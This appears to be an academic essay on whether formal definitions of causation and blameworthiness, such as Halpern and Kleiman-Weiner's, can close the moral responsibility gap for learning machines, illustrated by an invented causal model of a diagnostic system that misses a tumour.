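# Can Formal Definitions of Responsibility Close the Responsibility Gap for Autonomous Systems?

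## Kinds of responsibility, causal models and an example case

A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody deserves it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, used the term for machines that learn, and argued that their makers and operators cannot predict or control them well enough to answer for what the machines do. Philosophers have disputed this ever since. Meanwhile, computer scientists and logicians have written exact definitions of causation, blame and responsibility. For instance, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave a formula that measures an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies to any person or machine whose options, beliefs and preferences we can write down.

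It is less clear how much the number helps someone who worries about the responsibility gap. A formal definition closes the gap if it shows that someone really has the missing kind of responsibility. It merely relabels the gap if it shows only that someone has a different, weaker kind, or if it assigns the missing kind by stipulation. To tell the two apart, we have to know which kind of responsibility is at issue, and the word "responsible" covers at least five kinds.

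### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of the word, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapted his list for AI systems. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, explain some of the differences through a scientist who works with a glass tube full of toxins. With a few additions, their laboratory can illustrate all five:

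- *Causal responsibility* is having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. A fly gets into the scientist's eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die.
- *Culpability* is deserving blame for an outcome. The scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose.
- *Accountability* is owing others an explanation of an outcome and facing their judgement. The head of the laboratory has to explain the deaths to a safety board, which may then discipline him.
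- *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may hold without fault. The manufacturer of the tube has to pay the families because the glass was defective, although its inspectors did everything they should have.
- *Responsibility for a role or task* is a duty or job that comes with a position. The scientist has to check her tubes for cracks before she uses them.

The wording for accountability follows Bovens, who in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Other writers use the terms differently. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean being open to blame and demands for apology, which is closer to culpability as defined here. Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility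 together, including liability.

Legal liability is distinct from moral responsibility. A statute that makes manufacturers pay for whatever their machines do would settle who compensates the victim, but it would not show that any manufacturer deserved blame. Lauwaert and Oimann therefore confine the gap to moral responsibility. Nobody thinks causal responsibility is missing, since people build and deploy these machines. Engineers also keep their duties when a machine becomes hard to predict. Lauwaert and Oimann think that, if anything, engineers then have to consider its possible effects more carefully.

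The kinds of responsibility are connected, though, which is probably why people confuse them. Nobody is culpable for an outcome they had no part in bringing about, so culpability requires causal responsibility. Causal responsibility does not require culpability, as the example of the fly in the eye shows. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service there, advising people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They reply that investigators cannot work out how a patient came to harm without talking about causes, and should instead remember that whoever or whatever caused the harm is not necessarily to blame.

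Porter and colleagues find a similar slide in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which holds that ethical responsibility and liability should "always" fall on human actors according to their role in the system's life cycle. They argue that having a role is not enough to make someone responsible or liable, because an unexpected event in a system's surroundings can lead it to do harm without any role-holder having done anything wrong. They also deny that AI systems can have moral or legal duties, so on their view such systems have only tasks.

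Liability has the loosest requirements of the five kinds of responsibility. An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and some criminal offences, mostly regulatory ones, require no guilty state of mind.

### The two conditions on culpability

Deserving blame takes more than having made a difference. Philosophers usually name two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the agent had the right kind of control over what it did. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what its action might bring about. Most philosophers think each condition is necessary for praise or blame, and that the two together are sufficient.

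In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If somebody shoved John into the button, he fails the control condition. If he pressed it freely but thought it was a light switch, he controlled his action but didn't know what it would do, so he seems to fail the epistemic condition. But his ignorance may be his own fault, for example if he never bothered to read a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that such culpable ignorance does not excuse him, or at least not completely, because he should have known what the button did.

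Philosophers disagree about how much John has to foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman and Vargas think he must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow, here that Mary might break her arm. Fischer and Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, such as that someone might get hurt. Many writers also replace actual foresight with reasonable foreseeability, which depends on what John could have been expected to realise. These differences matter little in the treadmill case, but they matter more for a developer who knows that her product will fail some patients and cannot know which.

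Developers of learning systems are often in that position, because nobody can work out from such a system's design how it will behave. In a conventional program, as Matthias describes it, the programmer writes every statement, and anyone can inspect the code, find the faulty line and change it. A neural network learns from examples instead. A training procedure adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between its units to shrink the difference between its output and the output its trainers want. What the network learns is spread over those weights, and the trainers may be unable to state it as a rule. So they test the network, but the results cover only the kinds of case they thought to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) imagines a system trained to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns.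 The system may learn to detect the snow, in which case it would do well on similar pictures but call a wolf in a town a husky. Some systems also keep learning after release, so old test results may no longer describe them. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examined such limits on prediction and explanation for robots that learn from experience. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes. This is a stronger claim than the point requires, because an engineer who could read parts of a network might still be unable to tell what it will do with the next image.

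### A missed tumour

One of Matthias's examples is a program by Zhou and colleagues that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. Such systems are meant for places without an experienced senior pathologist, such as underdeveloped rural areas. The designers made missed cancers highly improbable by having the program assume that a cancer cell is present when in doubt, which leads to more false alarms. Matthias is therefore concerned about false alarms and the financial and emotional damage they do to healthy patients.

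Suppose instead that the system misses a real tumour, the error its designers worked hardest to prevent. A clinician receives the system's result and can order a scan, but she is not a pathologist and cannot judge the slide herself. She lacks this expertise in the example because Matthias dismisses human checking as a trivial solution, since a clinic with an expert to verify each diagnosis would not need the machine. The developer decides when to release the system. The case and any numbers attached to it are invented for illustration and are not based on any real system's error rate.

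Four variables describe it, each with the value 1 or 0:

- R is 1 if the developer releases the system now and 0 if she holds it for more testing.
- A is 1 if the system reports "clear" and 0 if it reports "refer".
- K is 1 if the clinician accepts the report and 0 if she orders a scan.
- H is 1 if a tumour goes untreated and 0 otherwise.

In the actual case, all four variables are 1. The developer released the system, it reported "clear", the clinician accepted the report, and the patient's tumour went untreated. For this patient, H is 1 exactly when R, A and K are all 1. If the developer had withheld the system, the clinician would have ordered a scan.

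### The case as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that describe how the variables depend on one another. It allows one to compute what would have happened if something had gone differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a version with two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the *exogenous* variables, while an equation within the model determines the value of each *endogenous* variable. An agent's action is endogenous, and an exogenous variable determines which action the agent takes.

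In the tumour case R, A, K and H are endogenous. Three exogenous variables stand behind them. U_R covers whatever moved the developer to release or hold, such as a deadline or a good run of tests. U_A covers whatever fixed the system's report, chiefly its trained weights and this patient's image. U_K is 1 if the clinician is disposed to accept a report when she gets one. The equations are:

- R = U_R
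- A = U_A
- K = R × U_K
- H = R × A × K

The equation for K captures the stipulation about the scan. If the developer does not release the system, there is no report to accept, so K is 0 and the clinician orders a scan. A stands for the system's output for this patient's image, so it has a value even if the developer withholds the system and nobody at the clinic sees that output.

A *context* is a choice of values for the exogenous variables, and a model together with a context is a *causal setting*. No variable here depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so each context gives exactly one solution, which we can find by solving the equations in order. In the actual context, U_R, U_A and U_K are all 1, so R = 1 and A = 1. Then K = 1 × 1 = 1, and H = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

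A model also leaves a great deal out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose equations assume there is enough oxygen to keep the flame lit but don't include it as a variable. The equation for H likewise assumes that the patient has a tumour, that a scan would find it and that treatment would follow. For a patient without a tumour, H would be 0 whatever anyone did.

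To compute what would have happened otherwise, one makes an *intervention*, which replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. For the case where the developer holds the system, R = 0 replaces R = U_R. R does not appear in the equation for A, so A stays at 1. K becomes 0 × 1 = 0, and the clinician orders a scan. H becomes 0 × 1 × 0 = 0. The counterfactual "had the developer held the system, the tumour would not have gone untreated" is therefore true in this causal setting. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notation, it is [R ← 0](H = 0), with the intervention in square brackets and its result in round ones.

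Setting A or K to 0 works the same way:

| | R | A | K | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R set to 0: the developer holds the system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0: the system reports "refer" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K set to 0: the clinician orders a scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the row where A is 0, K stays at 1 because the clinician accepts the report, which now sends the patient on for treatment.

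The last row shows how intervening on a variable differs from learning its value. Someone who heard that the clinician had ordered a scan might reasonably wonder whether the developer had held the system back, since that would explain the order. Setting K to 0 does not support that inference, because K is no longer determined by its equation and R remains 1. An intervention can change the variables that depend on the one being set, but not its causes.

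These results depend on the equations being right. The claim that holding the system would have saved the patient rests entirely on the stipulation that the clinician would then have ordered a scan. That is not obvious in the remote clinics Matthias had in mind, where a clinician with no pathologist and no machine might have sent the patient home. If the equations reflected this, setting R to 0 would leave H at 1. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald addresses the separate question of what makes a model an apt representation for analysing causation.

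The equations also represent the developer, the software and the clinician in the same way, each as a variable with two possible values, with nothing to mark which are people. They leave out what the developer believed when she released the system, including how likely she thought a missed tumour was. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have to add this separately, so they describe an agent's uncertainty before it acts as a set of causal settings, each with a probability. A developer who is unsure how the clinician will behave, or even which equations are right, assigns probability to several settings.

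## The argument that learning machines leave no one to blame

### From coder to creator

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual marks the boundary between the two cases, because the operator learns from it what to expect and so has control over the machine. Sometimes common knowledge takes the place of a manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects candles to explode.

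In some accidents, neither of them is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. The technician is not responsible for the loss, and Matthias thinks nobody else is either. Society blames no one and spreads the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

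Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers around ground that looks difficult. It falls into a hole again. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias gives two similar examples. An elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power runs into a child.

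Matthias goes through four types of system to explain how programmers came to lose control. *Symbolic systems*, such as programs that diagnose motor faults, apply explicit rules. The programmer may not know in what order the program will search through them, but she can read and correct every rule. *Neural networks* contain no rules she can read, so she can only test them. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use (reinforcement learning). An elevator system that does this has to try bad ways of sending its cars around to find good ones, so its makers have to permit errors. *Genetic algorithms* imitate evolution by creating many candidate solutions, such as lists of left and right turns through a maze, discarding the ones that fail and recombining the rest. In genetic programming the candidates are themselves programs, which puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer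 and her product. *Autonomous agents* act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

Matthias describes the programmer changing over this progression from a coder into a creator of "software organisms". The machine's behaviour depends less on her and more on the environment in which it learns.

The four types do not support his conclusion equally well. By his own account, people can inspect and correct an expert system, so it hardly reduces the programmer's control. Autonomous agents differ from other programs in where they act, which has little to do with learning. If the developer in the tumour case fixed the network's weights before release, her system does not experiment in the clinic. For a system like hers, the only remaining argument is that she could not have predicted, by reading the weights or by testing, what it would report for this patient's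 image.

Matthias thinks it is unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, because simple programs that people can verify cannot handle planetary exploration or automated diagnosis, and most citizens would not want to leave such tasks undone. Human supervision fails when the machine has information its supervisor lacks, or works too fast for her. Society therefore faces the responsibility gap, and he concludes that moral practice and legislation need to address it, but he does not offer a solution.

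### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws a more drastic conclusion about weapons. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or misunderstood orders. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

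The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned their customers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle has accepted that risk. More importantly, Sparrow thinks, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

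That seems to leave the commanding officer, and according to Sparrow armed forces prefer this answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he rejects it for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does.

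As for the machine, Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way we would take seriously. No existing or planned weapon comes close to meeting this condition. If one could suffer in this way, an army would have as much reason to mourn it as to mourn a soldier, and would have lost its reason for building it.

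Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes his own decisions, so the officer who sends him out does not fully control him, but the child does not understand the morality of his actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects these weapons to remain between full human control and responsibility for their own actions for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow argues that using these weapons is unethical because, in a just war, someone must be able to take responsibility for each death. He considers this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and thinks the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why. Occasional accidents that fail to meet this requirement are regrettable, but a weapon violates it if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines violate it too. An army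 could insist that the officer answer for everything the weapon does, but it would then risk punishing her for things she could not control.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) agrees that the burden must stay with the humans who decide on the use of force. He adds that a commander may also have dirty hands if she refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

Sparrow also does not think that having a human approve each attack would remove the problem. He describes research into computers that would tell fighter pilots which objects around them are probably hostile, and asks whether a pilot who relied on one would be responsible if its information was wrong. The clinician in the tumour case is in much the same position, because she makes the final decision but cannot check the report she acts on.

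People often cite Matthias and Sparrow together, but their arguments rely on different features of the machine. Matthias argues that a responsibility gap arises because nobody can predict what the machine will do. Sparrow thinks that unpredictability alone might leave the commander responsible, as with artillery, and that a gap opens only when the machine acts on its own ends. A program that sorts microscope images has no such ends in any obvious sense, so on Sparrow's reasoning, whoever decided to use it would be responsible for its mistakes, as a commander might be for shells that land off target. Any responsibility gap left by the missed tumour would therefore come from the program's unpredictability, as Matthias argues.

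### Five premises

With that difference noted, both arguments fit one pattern:

1. Nobody is culpable for a harm unless they controlled the act that caused it and could have foreseen that act.
2. The people who made and used the machine could not have foreseen the harmful act.
3. They did not control it.
4. The machine cannot be culpable.
5. The harm nevertheless calls for blame.

Therefore there is a responsibility gap: the harm calls for blame and nobody is culpable.

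The conclusion follows only if no one besides the makers, the users and the machine could be to blame. The company might be, since some philosophers treat companies as agents that can be responsible in their own right. Da Silva (2024) replies in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* that blaming the company would not always fill the gap. He imagines a diagnostic tool built in a garage by several people who each work on a part of it. They are too loosely organised to count as a group agent, and their individual failings may not add up to full responsibility for the harm it causes.

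Premise 1 makes both control and foresight necessary for culpability. Showing that the developer is culpable therefore requires either weakening premise 1 or refuting both premise 2 and premise 3. Showing that she had control is not enough if she could not have known what would happen.

Formal definitions bear most directly on premises 2 and 4. A definition of blameworthiness that takes an agent's probabilities as input can replace the vague question of what the developer could have foreseen with an exact one, which matters for whether she was negligent about a risk she could estimate. A definition that applies to any agent with options, beliefs and preferences also applies to machines, even though premise 4 rules them out. Some philosophers dispute premise 4 without using formulas. Tigard denies that there is a "techno-responsibility gap", partly because he thinks we can hold AI systems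 to account by correcting their behaviour. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) takes the term from him. The other three premises depend more on what culpability is and what it is for, which a formula alone cannot settle.

### Four gaps, one of them about blame

The conclusion concerns culpability alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use the phrase "responsibility gap" for at least four problems, and that Matthias wrote about just one of them. Here are the four, with examples adapted to the missed tumour:

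| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody deserves blame for the untreated tumour |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The clinician cannot tell the patient why the result was "clear" |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A health authority bought the system from a private company and cannot explain how it works |
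| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers think only about the system's technical benefits |

Moral and public accountability are two forms of accountability as the previous section defined it, and active responsibility is close to responsibility for a role or task. A remedy for one gap may not close another. If engineers made the system's reports easy to explain, the clinician could give the patient an explanation, but it would not follow that anyone deserved blame. A court might also find a developer culpable while the clinician still had no explanation to offer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the gaps are connected, and they criticise proposals to deal with all of them through a better technical tool or a new liability rule.

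### Whether blame requires control and foresight

People sometimes give up control on purpose, which complicates Premise 1, even though the premise looks like common sense. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand describe the paradox that technology gives humanity more control over its surroundings while also creating risks that we can hardly control. They cite Di Nucci's claim that people use autonomous technologies precisely to gain control. A developer who hands a task to a learning system to get better results, and then pleads that she had no control over it, may sound like a drunk driver who pleads that he could not steer.

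The driver is culpable because he had control earlier, when he decided to drink. Premise 1 should therefore count control that an agent had when making an earlier choice. But the driver also knew what drink does to people. If we trace the developer's culpability back to the day she released the system, we have to ask what she could have foreseen then, which brings in premise 2. So the comparison does not refute the argument, but it does make the argument depend mostly on foresight.

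Mason, as Gogoshin reports, raises a different objection. It concerns biases, which people are traditionally thought not to control. For instance, a man might interrupt women more often than men without noticing. Mason proposes that this man can become responsible for the interruptions by taking responsibility for them, even though he lacked full control and was not at fault for his ignorance. If so, responsibility does not always require control or foresight.

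This probably does not extend to the developer. Mason limits it to the agent's own actions and finds its value in close personal relationships. The system's report is not the developer's action in any ordinary sense, and she has never met the patient. Enoch's version, as Da Silva describes it, is broader because it covers things in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, which might well include a developer's product. But on this version a person becomes responsible only through an act of will, so it does not cover a developer who never performs one.

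In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think that disputes like this one go back to a disagreement older than AI. On one view, facts about who *is* responsible determine whom we may hold responsible, so control and knowledge are real requirements that our practices can get wrong. On the other view, which they trace to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), our practices of *holding* each other responsible come first. Attitudes such as resentment and gratitude constitute responsibility and are not merely evidence of it. Oimann and Tollon looked at seven authors on the responsibility gap and found none who both believed in the gap and gave priority to our practices.

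The practice-first view seems to imply that people could close the responsibility gap simply by starting to blame developers. The worry is that small children would not become blameworthy if most people started to blame them. Defenders of the view reply that blame must also be fitting. But people ordinarily accept "I couldn't have known" as an excuse when they judge whether blame fits, so a practice-first philosopher can keep something like premise 1, at least until the practice changes.

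### Whether anyone controlled the machine

Himmelreich, one of the philosophers Da Silva discusses, argues that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, because they can choose not to deploy them. On his account, roughly, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from her order and would not occur without it, and if this holds across relevantly similar situations. Himmelreich leaves the epistemic condition aside, so his argument, if it works, refutes premise 3 but not premise 2.

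The developer in the tumour case meets part of this standard, because the outcome depended on her decision to release the system, as the intervention R = 0 showed. But that dependence is not enough by itself. A burglar would not have burgled a house if his parents had never had a child, yet nobody thinks they controlled the burglary.

Himmelreich's requirement about similar situations makes the standard harder to meet, and whether the developer meets it depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose the system misses one tumour in a hundred, and clinics use it on 1,000 patients who have tumours. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. If the developer releases the system, it will almost certainly miss somebody's tumour, and if she holds it back, it will miss none, so she controls whether there are any misses. But for this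 particular patient, release carried only a 1 per cent chance of a miss. In most situations like the actual one, the system would have reported "refer" and the patient would have been treated.

Matthias anticipates something like this in a footnote about elevators, where he says that statistical knowledge does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. That inference seems hasty, because a developer who releases a system with a known rate of misses has chosen to let those misses happen, and we can ask whether she chose well. But his point does support the narrower claim that she did not control the one error the family wants someone to answer for. Premise 3 is plausible if "the harmful act" means this patient's wrong report, but much less so if it means wrong reports in general.

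How people use a system also affects how much control they keep. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use AI in ways that extend their will and keep them responsible. A clinic that decided in advance which patients should get a scan, whatever the system reported, would keep more control than one that let the system's report decide every case. Da Silva finds attempts to locate someone with enough control compelling, but thinks they rest on disputed empirical claims. That seems fair, since how much a commander or clinician can direct varies from case to case.

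Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, accept that control is the problem but reject Matthias's framing. They call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and propose *control gaps* instead. A control gap arises when the causal control an agent exercises differs from the moral control it should possess or emulate. The diagnostic system, for example, determines what the clinician reads, but it cannot weigh what a missed cancer means for the patient as a conscientious pathologist would. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving humans meaningful control over them, safety engineering, and social control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and replaces it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps"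 and "control misalignments".

This change of subject has some merit, because engineers and institutions can work on a missing kind of control before anyone gets hurt. But it does not tell the family whom to blame for a tumour that has already gone untreated. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also propose a duty of moral control. If the developer had such a duty and neglected it, she may be culpable for the neglect. If she did everything the duty required and the system still missed the tumour, the original argument applies again.

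### Whether the harm calls for blame

Premise 5 is the hardest to interpret. The other premises imply that nobody deserves blame for the harm, so it cannot mean that somebody does. It might mean only that people want somebody to blame. In that case it is often true, but the gap is then a frustrated wish, which does not always matter morally. The gap is troubling only if victims or society lose something important when nobody is culpable.

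One possible loss, identified by Danaher, is trust in the rule of law. As Gogoshin summarises his view, the public expects the law to deal with its urge for retribution, and may lose that trust if machines cause harm for which nobody can be punished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite him on the danger that people will look for a scapegoat. Gogoshin reports two replies. Kraaijeveld offers a debunking explanation of retributive intuitions, and Königs points out that sanctions can have purely forward-looking justifications and still satisfy the desire for justice. Gogoshin notes that Kraaijeveld's reply may not address Danaher's worry, which is about what people will do if they feel cheated of retribution, whether or not the feeling is justified. Königs's reply addresses the worry more directly, but it depends on whether such sanctions would in fact satisfy the public.

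Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add three reasons why gaps in culpability matter. Developers who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people find it harder to direct their anger at a legitimate target and make sense of what happened. The law can address incentives and compensation without finding anyone culpable, for instance through strict liability, so the first two reasons support premise 5 only indirectly. The third is more specific to blame. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of harm for which nobody is responsible.

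Matthias gives a counterexample to any general form of premise 5. When the remote-controlled vehicle fell into the hole on Mars, nobody was responsible, and he saw nothing wrong with that. Why should we treat the learning vehicle's fall differently? He says that leaving such cases without a responsible party conflicts with our sense of justice, but his own example suggests that it doesn't always. Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". As Da Silva reports the argument, a gap is real only if nobody is responsible, the machine's autonomy is the reason, and the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. Königs thinks most supposed examples fail these conditions, and he quickly dismisses the idea that a gap also involves a demand to hold somebody to account.

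Da Silva answers that the demand is robust in some cases and that there are principled reasons to take it seriously. The surrendering soldiers are probably the best example. The act Sparrow describes would be a war crime if a human did it, and the relatives still seem entitled to know who was responsible when a machine did it. The missed tumour is less clear. We do not blame competent pathologists who miss a tumour despite taking proper care, so it is odd to insist on blame when a carefully tested machine makes the same error. Premise 5 thus seems strong for some machine harms but weak for others, and weakest where the machine replaces a fallible expert and does no worse.

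Gogoshin has a more radical reason to deny that anything important is missing. She assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible and that gaps arise, but she doubts the value of blame, or at least of the kind that requires *basic desert*, where people deserve blame simply for what they did and not because blaming them does any good. Sceptics about moral responsibility deny that anyone deserves blame in this sense. Gogoshin does not adopt their theoretical commitments, but she thinks that blaming practices do harm and that the good they aim at, such as responsible behaviour, can be achieved in other ways. She thinks most of the debate takes the value of moral responsibility for granted, and she counts Danaher's more recent work among the few exceptions.

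If she is right, machines have not made matters worse, because deserved blame was already scarce. Others give less sweeping reasons for denying that the gap is new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that bureaucracies and corporations produce gaps in culpability without any learning machines, through the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to allocate responsibility for it. Lauwaert and Oimann want to keep that problem separate from the responsibility gap. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The bow doors were open, the ship was unstable and the captain had no warning lights, among other failings. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to find out how much responsibility each of them bore. A responsibility gap in the strict sense exists only if even the best investigation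 would find nobody culpable. Many hands can produce such a gap only if each person has a good excuse.

### Closing the gap and relabelling it

Several of these replies would put a name where the argument leaves a blank, and so would most formal definitions. We therefore need a way to decide when a name is enough. The following test is a proposal and not an established standard:

*An attribution closes the gap if the party it names meets the conditions for culpability on grounds independent of the definition, and if the verdict warrants blame. Otherwise it relabels the gap.*

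If we define whoever released a system as being to blame for everything that follows, the developer in the tumour case is culpable. But the definition is our only reason to think so, so it relabels the gap rather than closing it. The case would be different if she had seen test results in which the system kept missing one type of tumour, and had released it anyway to meet a deadline. She would have known the danger and could have waited, so she would be culpable regardless of how anyone defines responsibility. A definition that implied she was to blame would then be correct about her, and would show that premises 2 and 3 were false in her case.

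The verdict must warrant blame, so weaker findings, such as causal responsibility, are not enough. The developer is causally responsible for the untreated tumour, but nobody should resent her for that alone. Even a verdict that warrants blame may not fully close the gap, which Da Silva describes as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories allow us to assign and how much seems appropriate. If a sound definition gave the developer a very small share of blame for a death, most of the mismatch might remain.

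In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Suppose a general signs, and the weapon then bombs the surrendering soldiers. The general must now answer to the relatives and perhaps resign. But signing did not give her any foresight of the bombing or control over it, so by the proposed test it renames the gap without closing it. She might be culpable for signing recklessly, but the grounds would then be her recklessness, not her signature. Da Silva similarly thinks such arrangements risk confusing moral responsibility for what happened with being the person who has to answer for it.

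Relabelling can still be worth doing. Da Silva says that someone who is not fully responsible *fills* a gap if she does what a responsible person would have to do, such as apologise or pay compensation. Doing so does not close the gap under the proposed test, but the patient's family may well care more about an apology and money than about whether anyone strictly deserved blame.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the conditions for culpability, which are disputed. A developer who took responsibility for her system's errors might pass on Enoch's view but would fail on Matthias's. So a claim that some definition closes the gap is incomplete without an account of culpability. The test is, however, compatible with the view that our practices of holding people responsible come before facts about being responsible. Someone who holds that view can look for the independent grounds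 in those practices, by asking whether people would find it fitting to resent the developer once they knew what she did.

A critic who denies premise 5 would have little use for this test, since she thinks no blame was ever missing. She would judge an attribution by whether it does something useful, such as getting the victims compensated or making the next accident less likely, without placing an unacceptable burden on the person named. A formula that helped a regulator decide which developers should do more testing could meet that standard even if none of those developers had done anything wrong.

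## Causal responsibility and why it is not blame

Culpability requires causal responsibility, so formal accounts of responsibility usually start from a definition of *actual causation*. This is a relation between particular events, such as this developer's release of the system and this patient's untreated tumour. The standard legal test for it is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

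The but-for test gives the wrong result when something else would have produced the same outcome. In a stock example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy waits with a rock he would have thrown if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but her throw fails the test because the bottle would have shattered anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this version.

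### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. In a causal model M with context u, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ, where ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that causal setting.
- AC2: There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
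- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

In the tumour case, the developer released the system and the tumour went untreated (R = 1 and H = 1), so AC1 holds. Setting R to 0 with W empty makes H equal 0, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because R is a single variable. The same reasoning applies to the report (A = 1) and the clinician's acceptance of it (K = 1), so all three are causes. The definition does not single out one of them as *the* cause.

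W matters in the remote clinic mentioned earlier, where a clinician without the machine would have sent the patient home. Let J be 1 if she sends the patient home on her own judgement, so J = 1 − R. H is now 1 if R × A × K = 1 or if J = 1. Setting R to 0 makes J equal 1, so the tumour goes untreated either way and the release fails the but-for test. But if we hold J at its actual value of 0 and set R to 0, H becomes 0, so the release is a cause. This fits what happened, since the patient went untreated because of a wrong report and not because of the clinician's own judgement.

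### Degrees of responsibility

Causation under this definition is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* to distinguish a voter who helps elect Mr B by 11 votes to 0 from one who helps elect him by 6 to 5. The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on X, or 0 if X = x is not a cause.

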